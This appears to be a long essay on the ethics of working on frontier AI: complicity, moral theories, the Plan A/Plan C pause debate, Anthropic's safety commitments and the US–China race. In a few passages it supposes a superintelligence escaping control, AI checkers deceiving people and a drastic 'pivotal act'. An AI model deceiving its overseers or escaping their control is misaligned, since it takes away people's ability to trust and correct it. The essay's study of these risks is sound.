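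Defenders of building AI can reply that disease already endangers everyone, and that accepting some risk from AI might improve each person's prospects, which Bostrom compares to accepting the risk of surgery. This is more plausible for the old and ill than for healthy children, who could probably wait decades for a safer launch. But a company that launches now imposes the same danger on all of them.

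One engineer adds very little to this danger, about three chances in a million in the earlier example with a 50% risk of catastrophe and 80% replacement. A long car journey carries a similar chance of a fatal crash, and few people think such journeys are wrong. But a crash kills only a few people, and Parfit's warning against ignoring tiny chances applies when everyone's life is at stake.

### Complicity

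A person can do wrong without making any difference to the outcome. Howard-Snyder's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an SS officer called Franz who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the victim, and Hans's readiness to do it does not excuse him.

Franz did the act himself, whereas an engineer is one member of a large team. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. His central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew noticeably changed the outcome, but the crews destroyed the city together and each meant to do its part. Nefsky asked why someone whose act has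 no effect should count as a member of the group that causes a harm. On Kutz's account, they count as a member because they intend to take part.

An engineer who takes the pre-training job intends to help build the next model. Unlike the Dresden crews, who meant to bomb a city, AI engineers don't mean to kill anyone, but together they deliberately build a system that some of them think could kill everyone. They are complicit only if imposing that risk is wrong, but in that case they share in the wrong even if the disaster never happens. An argument from complicity therefore can't show that building AI is wrong, though it can show that responsibility extends well beyond the executives in charge.

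In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. A person's complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they contribute, how central their contribution is, and whether they share the wrongdoer's aims. By these standards, an engineer who designs training runs, understands the danger and could easily find other work is more complicit than a cook in the company canteen, but probably less complicit than the executive who decides to release the model.

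Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can sometimes be the right choice. They discuss the Rwandan refugee camps of the 1990s, where aid workers' supplies kept refugees alive but also fed men who had carried out the genocide. An engineer might likewise have good reasons to work for a company that is doing wrong, and still bear some responsibility for the wrong.

### George the chemist

In Bernard Williams's 1973 example from *Against Utilitarianism*, George, a chemist reluctant to work on weapons, has other reasons to take the job besides keeping it from a keener chemist. He has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job, and poor health limits the work he can do. His wife has to go out to work, which puts the family under great strain, and their small children are suffering. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical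 and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory won't disappear if George refuses, and that a keener chemist will take the job. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right, let alone obviously right. He thinks utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make up his life, and he can't treat it as just one more thing to weigh against another chemist's zeal.

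Critics reply that George is putting his wish to feel innocent above everyone else's safety, since his children will go on suffering and the weapons will arrive sooner. The philosopher Ingmar Persson finds "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in this way of thinking, and asks why people should care more about their own violations of rights than about other people's.

Williams discusses a similar complaint about another character, Jim, who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Someone might call Jim squeamish if he refuses. Williams answers that a critic who says this adds no new argument, and only invites Jim to see his own feelings as a utilitarian would. If shooting is the best choice, a utilitarian has to regard Jim's horror as irrational and give it no weight. A utilitarian who did count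 irrational feelings might have to expel a harmless minority because a prejudiced majority disliked having them around.

George therefore can't rest his case on how bad the job would make him feel. His best reason to refuse is that he would be developing the weapons himself. How much that should count is disputable, and Williams's own treatment of Jim suggests that it isn't decisive, since he allows that someone might conclude that Jim should shoot and doubts only that this is obvious. But Jim has a stronger reason to accept than George does, because Jim could save nineteen people and the captives are begging him to accept, while George could only slow some research down.

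The clean-hands objection is weaker against many AI engineers than against George, because their replacements may be no more reckless than they are. Williams thought George's choice was too obscure to set an example, but researchers who resign from AI companies over safety now make the news. However, the AI engineer might be helping to cure diseases, while George's laboratory works on weapons.

### Other people's later choices

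An engineer who trains a model doesn't control whether executives release it or how customers use it, and a catastrophe might depend on a bad decision by any of them. People often think a later free choice transfers responsibility to whoever makes it. For example, nobody blames a shop for selling a kitchen knife that a customer then uses to stab someone.

People would blame a shop for selling a knife to a customer who had said he planned to hurt someone with it. Other people's later choices are a weaker excuse when they are easy to predict. A frontier company trains a model in order to use or sell it, so its engineers can't claim that they didn't foresee the release. A mathematician whose theorem turns out ten years later to speed up training has a much better excuse. Responsibility must have a limit because, as Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued, almost anything people do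 could lead to harm in the distant future. If they had to avoid all such harm, they would have to do as little as possible.

In a catastrophe, the AI itself might do the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Quinn. You are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run on to reach the people in the water. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, because the train is acting as your agent. A company that kept a dangerous system running for the cures it might find would be in a similar position.

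Researchers who helped build AI and have since changed their minds may owe more than people who never worked on it. Jason Hanna considers someone who poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it. It seems the poisoner should give the warning even if they could save five strangers from drowning instead. A researcher who believes their past work has made catastrophe more likely would similarly have a special duty to help prevent it, and resigning might not be enough to fulfill that duty.

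### Does it matter what the researcher believes?

Two engineers might do identical work even though one thinks it has a 20% chance of leading to extinction and the other thinks the chance is practically zero. It isn't obvious whether they are equally right or wrong to do it.

Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They thought this very unlikely, and they tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. A report that three of them published the next year still called further work on the question "highly desirable". Scientists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, so if the physicists were wrong to go ahead, it was because they weren't certain of this at the time.

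An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson supports judging people's choices by the evidence they had. A doctor is treating a minor skin complaint and can choose from three drugs. One would partly relieve it, one would cure it completely, and one would kill the patient. The doctor knows which drug gives partial relief but can't tell the other two apart. The doctor should prescribe the partial remedy, even though one of the other drugs would certainly work better. By the same reasoning, an engineer with good evidence of danger can be right to refuse to build AI even if it would have been safe.

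Sincerely believing that AI is safe isn't enough to justify building it. If it were, people could avoid doing wrong by never looking into the danger. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of passengers. Clifford thought he was guilty of their deaths when it sank, and would have been just as guilty of wrongdoing if it had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe. An engineer with a large salary and shares in an AI company has a similar motive to believe that AI is safe.

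The heads of AI companies can't claim to be unaware of the danger. Häggström notes that Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". To defend their work, they have to argue that the risk is worth taking or that it would be greater without them.

People can turn down a job building AI on weak evidence that it is dangerous, but a government needs much better evidence to ban it. If an engineer refuses because of baseless fears, the company has to hire somebody else, whereas a ban based on such fears could cause many patients to die for nothing.

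### How different moral theories judge the same engineer

Suppose the engineer with the pre-training offer puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, expects replacements to make up 80% of the lost work, and would be no more careful than those replacements.

On the earlier illustrative figures, refusing the job would save about 2,400 lives in expectation by giving safety researchers more time, but lose between 190 and 3,700 by delaying cures. An act consequentialist's answer therefore depends on how much AI would do for medicine. Under act consequentialism, there is no general duty to build AI or to avoid building it, but people have little freedom to choose their occupation. If another job would save more lives than either taking or refusing this one, the engineer should take that job instead.

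Someone who accepts a constraint against harming gives more weight to deaths the engineer helps to cause than to deaths the engineer fails to prevent. Giving twice as much weight to the deaths the engineer helps to cause would favour refusing even if the delay led to 3,700 deaths. The disagreement with consequentialism is sharpest when someone else would do exactly the same work if the engineer refused. A consequentialist then has no reason to prefer either choice, because the outcome is the same, while a defender of the constraint can point out that Franz did wrong even though Hans would have taken his place. But Franz tortured someone to death, and it is less clear that the constraint covers a tiny contribution to a risk.

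Immanuel Kant's best-known test is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. Suppose an engineer's principle is to build something that may kill everyone because others will build it anyway. If every frightened engineer acted on it, together they would create much of the danger that each treats as inevitable. Another engineer's principle might be to take dangerous jobs that would otherwise go to reckless people, which is much easier to will for everyone, but the first engineer can't honestly claim that motive. Kant also regarded helping others as an imperfect duty, so a Kantian probably wouldn't think anyone is obliged to build AI.

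Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits an act. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. A woman dying of cancer could object to a principle that forbids building AI, since it might remove her only chance of a cure. A healthy child could object to a principle that lets companies gamble with the child's whole life. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge such complaints by people's chances beforehand or by what actually happens to them. A 5% risk of extinction might be a good bet for the woman and a bad one for the child if complaints are judged by people's chances. But even a small risk is hard to justify if they are judged by what actually happens, because extinction would give everyone a very strong complaint.

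A contractualist could look for a principle that the woman and the child might both accept, such as permitting the engineer's work only at companies that would stop if their safety tests went badly. That would leave the woman most of her chance of a cure and give the child some protection. Before accepting the job, the engineer would have to find out whether the company would stop.

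## Should worried researchers stay at the most careful company?

Many people who fear AI build it anyway, and some have a better argument than "someone else will do it". They think that superintelligence is coming whether or not they help, that it will be less dangerous if careful people build it, and that a careful company with a lead over its rivals could use the extra time to make its systems safe. If they are right, an engineer at such a company helps it build superintelligence before a reckless company does.

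### Anthropic's reasons for competing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic looked for a "middle way" in which it would show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

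The strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the frontier, because few customers will choose a safer model that is much worse at their work, and politicians listen more to large companies than to small ones. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also thinks that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic's models misbehave less in everyday use than OpenAI's.

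One of Anthropic's own capabilities researchers wrote in an online discussion that capabilities work there reduces existential risk on balance, but has about a 25% chance of being a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. The researcher thought capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

The 25% is the chance that the researcher is wrong about the job, not the chance of extinction. A person can consistently accept such a gamble only if being wrong would do less than three times as much harm as being right would do good. Suppose the work lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point if the researcher is right and raises it by four if the researcher is wrong. On average, it then raises the risk by a quarter of a point. The mistakes of different employees don't cancel out either, because most employees rely on the same reasoning, so if one is wrong,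 the others probably are too.

### Plan A and Plan C

The dispute over this strategy became much more intense on 31 October 2026, when Scott Alexander divided plans for surviving superintelligence into two broad kinds in *Against SURA*. He adapted his labels for them from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop.

Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander hopes would last for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on ways to make people more intelligent, or governments would strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one version, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

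Plan C is for a world in which nobody manages to arrange a global pause and the race continues. It has four steps:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When they are on the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts.
3. They "burn the lead" by spending that time on alignment research.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, at the last moment before a less careful company overtakes them.

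If two careful companies are two months ahead of the nearest careless one, they can pause for two months before it catches up. Alexander wants them to save the pause for the end, when they could use very advanced AI systems in their research. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous, but says it is hard to think of a better plan if a global pause doesn't come in time.

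Alexander prefers Plan A but complains that people have stopped preparing for its failure. Until about 2023, most people who worried about AI thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, a pause looked more achievable, and Alexander thinks they were right to put more effort into it. But some now regard Plan C as a trick to distract them from Plan A, or would sacrifice it for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. He calls this attitude SURA. He fears that if the worried companies stop and the worried staff resign, the race will go on without them and nobody careful will be far enough ahead to slow down.

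Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees and adds an economic argument. Precautions such as closer monitoring or a delayed release are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead of its competitors and has some market power. If the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause today would waste the lead. But if he is right about the three years, governments also have longer to negotiate Plan A. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent of the company.

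Preparing for either Plan A or Plan C can damage the other. Plan C needs a few companies to be well ahead, whereas under Plan A, described in *AI 2040*, those companies share their research until dozens of others have caught up. A capabilities researcher who widens Anthropic's lead is helping with Plan C, but may also be leaving less time to prepare Plan A. Irving objects that Alexander's arguments don't work against a pause that ends if rivals don't follow.

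### Who needs an excuse?

Mowshowitz replied on 2 November. He accepts that Plan A may well fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival then lies in Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the people who keep building AI are the ones who have to justify their choice, whereas Alexander asks what the people who stop plan to do if the race continues.

Their starting points matter because nobody knows which plan will work. If the evidence is unclear, the engineer should leave under Mowshowitz's default but may stay under Alexander's. People usually put the burden of proof on whoever creates a danger. A firm that wants to store explosives beside a school has to show that this is safe, even if a worse firm has applied for the same site. Alexander can reply that the explosives are already there and the only question is who will guard them. Whether that description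 is fair depends on how certain it is that somebody will build superintelligence soon, which is also in dispute.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if some combination of four claims is true: alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz answers that SURA could be right even if all four were false, because there may be other reasons for it. He is very unsure about the first claim but respects people who believe it. He has much more sympathy with the second, though he doesn't generally judge acts by rules.

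Mowshowitz thinks Plan C would suffer if everyone worried about AI left the industry. But he expects that moderate versions of SURA would probably help both plans, although he isn't sure. A researcher who resigns and explains why, as Jacob Coxon did in September, may make politicians more willing to consider a pause. It could also help Plan C by showing executives that they will lose staff if they are careless.

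People who oppose resignations reply that whoever replaces a worried researcher will usually be slightly less competent and much less worried. One of them suggested that if only some of the worried researchers quit, AI might slow down by 1% while the field became 10% less aware of the danger. Those numbers are invented, but a company whose culture depends on its staff does face this problem. The argument for staying is weaker for researchers who have no influence on that culture, or who could influence more people from outside.

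### A plan that every side could use

On 28 November, Vitalik Buterin published *Contra Scott on SURA*, which compares Plan C to an openly nationalistic call to win the AI race. Although the two sound very different, because Alexander is thoughtful and regrets the situation, Buterin thinks they are the same in practice: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

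Buterin's objection draws on Alexander's own writing from the 2010s. Alexander argued that people should prefer "asymmetric weapons", which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric because good evidence is easier to find for a true claim. Violence works equally well for both sides, so it is symmetric. Buterin connects this idea with the Golden Rule and Kant's test. He thinks Plan C fails because every company that considers itself the good one can use it to justify going faster.

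Trying to lead in order to have more time for alignment would also defeat itself if every company did it. Only one company, or one small group, can be in the lead. If they all hurry to get ahead, they may come close to building superintelligence within weeks of each other. None would then have much time to spend on alignment, and they would have reached that point sooner than if none of them had tried to lead.

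Buterin's argument doesn't show that all the companies are equally careful. Someone could defend a narrower rule, that only the company with the best safety record may race. But nobody has the authority to say which company that is, so each would judge its own case. Independent inspectors might help. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, and they could check what the company does as well as what it says about itself.

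### What each analogy leaves out

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander said that he too wants a bargain that is good for everyone, first among all companies and governments and then among the careful companies. But he rejects telling the better side to surrender if the bargaining fails. He offered four analogies. Pace (2026) quotes them in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and then suggests four of his own.

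Alexander's first analogy is American politics. He thinks both main parties lie and include many bad people, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he compares SURA to telling Democratic candidates to drop out halfway through the race. The analogy captures the main danger of withdrawing, which is that the contest continues and the worse side wins. But it leaves out that another strong AI company may speed up the whole industry, whereas an extra candidate doesn't bring the election forward or make it more dangerous for voters.

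The war in Ukraine is a more serious comparison. Alexander thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert or arms makers to stop supplying them. Like Ukraine, a careful company may face opponents who won't stop if it does. But Russia attacked Ukraine, while Anthropic's founders chose to enter the race. Ukraine also aims its weapons at the invader, while a superintelligence that escaped Anthropic's control would endanger everyone, including the people Anthropic hoped to protect. And a company that stops training could start again, though from further behind, while a country that surrenders may never get its army back.

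Alexander would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons by treaty, but doesn't think any country should disarm completely while its enemies stay armed. This fits his support for a mutual pause in AI development. However, nuclear weapons deter enemies without being used, and the governments that own them control them fairly well. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so merely having one might be disastrous. SURA also asks companies to stop adding to what they have, which is closer to a freeze on new warheads than to disarmament.

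His last example is Twitter, which he hates but won't leave because he thinks bad people would then dominate it. This is a reasonable analogy for losing influence by leaving, but a weak one for building something dangerous, because one more user hardly makes Twitter worse.

Pace's analogies include a danger that all of Alexander's leave out. In one, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A group of citizens decides to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had already stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. Although the citizens are more careful than the cartels, they are also seizing power that nobody gave them, and the only assurance that they will give it back is their own promise.

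Another analogy involves three imaginary countries in a world where firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough of them to blackmail well-armed Goodistan, and Thirdistan starts building its own to finish before Badistan does. As with superintelligence, the weapons built for defense could kill everyone. But Thirdistan means to threaten people with extinction, while Anthropic says it wants to prevent extinction.

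Both stories also make the choice look easier than it is. Pace asks what the government should do after it has disrupted the first group's plans, whereas Plan C is for a world where nobody has stopped the reckless companies. If the cartels were a week from the capital and the army had fled, more people might support the second militia. Pace could answer that the second militia would say this whether or not it was true.

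In the third analogy, an addictive social network called TwitBook is killing its users. Some people build a competitor, FaceSpace, which is just as deadly, and plan to fix it once everyone has joined. As in Plan C, the dangerous product comes first and the repair later. The analogy exaggerates the present harm. Today's AI models aren't killing their users on anything like that scale, and the main danger comes from later models.

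In Pace's final case, which is the closest to an employee's choice, your company works on AI safety while another builds a doomsday device. Your company then decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Most people would say you shouldn't stay, but that is partly because a doomsday device has no use besides destruction. Anthropic's staff hope to build something that cures diseases, and many of them believe they can make it safe.

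None of the eight analogies includes that benefit to everyone. Bostrom's comparison with surgery does, but it leaves out the rivals. In an analogy with all the important features, several surgeons would compete to operate on a patient who hadn't agreed, and each would believe the others were worse. Even if one of them were the best, it might still be wrong for that surgeon to operate.

### Does the careful company stay careful?

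Under Plan C, a company has to become very successful in a fierce competition and then keep its promise to hold back its technology when that technology is worth more than ever. How it has treated earlier promises is therefore good evidence of whether it will keep this one.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that critics cited this decision when they launched *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that suits it, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

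The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, led the campaign. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre objects to the gap between the company's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, from the centre's own newsletter. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Irving, who defends conditional pauses.

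The signatures are better evidence that the signatories distrust Anthropic than that they agree on what it should do instead. They include Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and campaigns for faster AI progress, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. People who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up can both dislike a company that calls itself safe while racing, but they would give a worried engineer opposite advice.

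Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", and has spent a substantial share of its effort studying the risks and telling the public about them. His September essay helps explain why a company might avoid promising to stop alone. He wants the companies to slow down together, so that none of them gives up its commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead. Anthropic still restrains itself in some ways without waiting for others. It committed itself to the outside evaluators, and in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

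Someone who believes in Plan C can therefore see the February decision as sensible, because a company that stops while its rivals continue loses the lead on which the plan depends. But a commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. If Anthropic could withdraw that commitment once competition made it inconvenient, it could also decide at the last moment that it couldn't give up its lead. The evaluators and the six-week delay show that it will make some sacrifices now, but they are weak evidence of what it would do with a superintelligence almost finished and a rival two months behind.

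The financial costs of holding back have also grown. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic first sold shares to the public the day after the statement appeared, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors who pay that much expect very fast growth. Many employees will own shares too, so the people best placed to demand a pause will have a personal reason not to.

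In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the company a mixed verdict. He credits it with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and that it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. He points out that Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. Knowing which company is best may be enough for an engineer comparing job offers, but not for someone deciding whether to do this work at all.

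In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) suggests another test of the company's sincerity. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. By that standard, a company that races only because it can't stop the race should be doing everything it can to help end it. Amodei's call for slower progress and global coordination counts in his favour, but Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether AI could kill all humans.

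### Would a lead buy enough safety?

Even a company that kept its promise would need a lead long enough to make a difference. According to CA23, Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. Suppose a company reaches the brink of superintelligence with a 50% risk of catastrophe and spends its whole lead on safety. The table shows the remaining risk at three of the rates of progress that Bostrom considers.

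| Length of lead | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 49.6% | 47.2% | 41.3% |
| 2 months | 49.1% | 44.5% | 34.1% |
| 6 months | 47.4% | 35.4% | 15.8% |

A one-month lead is almost useless unless research at the brink goes extremely fast. It might go that fast if the company used its own advanced AI systems to do the research, but the company would then be relying on systems it didn't yet know it could trust. A six-month lead could make an enormous difference at the fastest rate. Supporters of Plan C therefore have good reason to want the careful companies further ahead, and capabilities researchers at those companies extend their lead.

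Plan C also lets rivals decide when the research ends, because the careful company releases its system when someone is about to overtake it, whether or not the system is safe. Decker thinks nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, since the AI systems used to check other AI systems could be deceiving people too. He offers this as an argument against pausing until alignment is solved, but it is at least as big a problem for Plan C, because a company that can't tell whether it has succeeded and has two weeks left will be strongly tempted to assume that it has.

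CA23 doubts that the story would end with the release. It infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company would use up its lead, let AI improve itself the rest of the way, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step to prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. Anthropic doesn't describe its plans that way. But any company that released the first superintelligence would have to hope that its system stopped later, more dangerous ones. Otherwise, the careful company's lead would have protected people only until the next release.

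### Does the careful company speed up its rivals?

If a company really waits until the last moment to build superintelligence, its rivals determine when superintelligence arrives. By working faster, the company reaches the point just before superintelligence sooner and waits there longer. The main attraction of capabilities work under Plan C is that it exchanges a period of ordinary safety research now for an equal period of much better safety research later.

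The exchange becomes worse if rivals speed up too. They can copy published methods, hire staff who know the unpublished ones, and raise money by pointing to the leader's profits. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on competitors copying Anthropic's safety practices, but they have at least as much reason to copy whatever makes its models more capable. He also writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

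A rough formula shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the careful company gets to the brink first and really spends its lead on safety. Let s be the share of any gain in speed that its rivals also make, and let k be how much faster safety research lowers the risk at the brink than it does now. Speeding up the careful company lowers the overall risk if

q × (1 − s) × k > 1

If research lowers the risk by 10% a year now and by 90% a year at the brink, k is about 22. If rivals pick up half of every gain, q needs only to be above about 9%, and the capabilities researcher has a strong case. If they pick up nine tenths, q has to be above about 46%, a demanding threshold when several companies are close together and commercial pressure is intense. If research at the brink lowers the risk by only 50% a year, k is about 6.6. The work is then worthwhile for q above about 30% if rivals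 pick up half of every gain, but never if they pick up nine tenths.

No one has measured any of these numbers, but the formula shows which facts a capabilities researcher should care about. People inside a company can observe two of them more easily than outsiders can: how quickly the company's methods reach competitors, and how its leaders behave when safety work would delay a release.

### Safety staff and capabilities staff

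SURA, as Alexander defines it, tells safety researchers to quit along with everyone else. The two groups have quite different reasons to stay.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains a move of this kind. At Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, he had led a team that studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. He left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave. Someone in such a job can do good even if Anthropic never gets a lead, because better methods for shaping an AI system's values could help any company, during a pause or a race. Safety researchers also learn more from the newest models than from older ones. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what can go wrong.

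The usual objection is that safety research makes the models more useful and so speeds up the race. For one researcher, this effect is probably small. In the earlier example with a 50% risk, an engineer who brought AI forward by 32 minutes raised the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. A safety researcher who sped it up by a tenth as much would raise the risk by about 0.3 in a million. They would still reduce the risk overall if their safety work lowered it by more than that, which a competent person working on an important problem could plausibly do.

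*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a stronger objection. It accepts that the company may never force safety staff to work on capabilities, but argues that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems of alignment. A safety team can reassure regulators, investors and new recruits even if its research achieves little, and extra minutes of progress are a poor measure of the harm from that reassurance.

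How much safety researchers help a company excuse its racing depends on their jobs. A researcher who can publish bad results, or whose tests can delay a release, makes it harder for the company to use safety as an excuse. One who writes reassuring reports that nobody acts on may be helping the company to race. Safety staff can tell which position they are in by looking at what happened the last time they found a serious problem.

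Capabilities staff have a harder time justifying staying, because the good their work does depends mostly on what the company does with it. If Anthropic fails to get a useful lead, or gets one and doesn't use it for safety, a faster training run has only brought the danger closer. Even if the company's strategy is sound, an individual may add little to its lead. If an engineer turns down a pre-training job and Anthropic instead hires a researcher from a less careful rival, the rival loses a researcher, and the gap between the companies might even grow.

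Capabilities researchers have influence that most safety staff lack, because the company can't build the next model without them. If enough of them would leave rather than help release an untested superintelligence, executives would have to take that into account. A researcher who stays for this reason should decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell colleagues before the share price and the pressure of a launch make it harder to say.

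## Does rivalry between states justify continuing?

Someone who distrusts every AI company may still want American researchers to continue because of China. The argument is that if researchers in democracies stop, an authoritarian state will build the most advanced AI and use it to dominate the world militarily and economically. Amodei shapes his plan for slower progress around this concern. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

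The argument depends on four claims: that China would carry on if American researchers stopped, that it would then overtake them, that a Chinese lead would be worse than a continued race, and that one more researcher makes a difference.

### How far behind is China?

The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters and anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a performance index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

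These gaps change quickly. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi on a different index in October.

China seems to be further behind in cybersecurity. In October, Barry found a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model in the study was China's GLM-5.3, because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on its own tests of slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. All these figures cover public models, and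 Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The difference in computing power is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. One of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect the Huawei centre to stay far behind until at least 2028. American export controls also make it hard for Huawei to improve its chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. China's advantage is that it is adding electricity supply quickly. In *In the AI race with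 the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) think this could help close the gap.

If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, China would catch up within months. But that pace may depend partly on American models. In an essay on slowing AI, Carlsmith considers a country with only a tenth of the leader's computing power that has to catch up through better algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the country would need a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped. China, with roughly a seventh of the leader's computing power, would need just under two years. The estimate is rough, because a pause might slow research everywhere or AI systems might speed it up. Whether China would need months or years depends a lot on how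 much its companies learn from American models.

### How American models help train Chinese ones

In distillation, developers give questions to a powerful "teacher" model and use its answers to train a smaller "student". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation suits developers who are short of chips, because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times. It is also legal and common outside China, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competitors.

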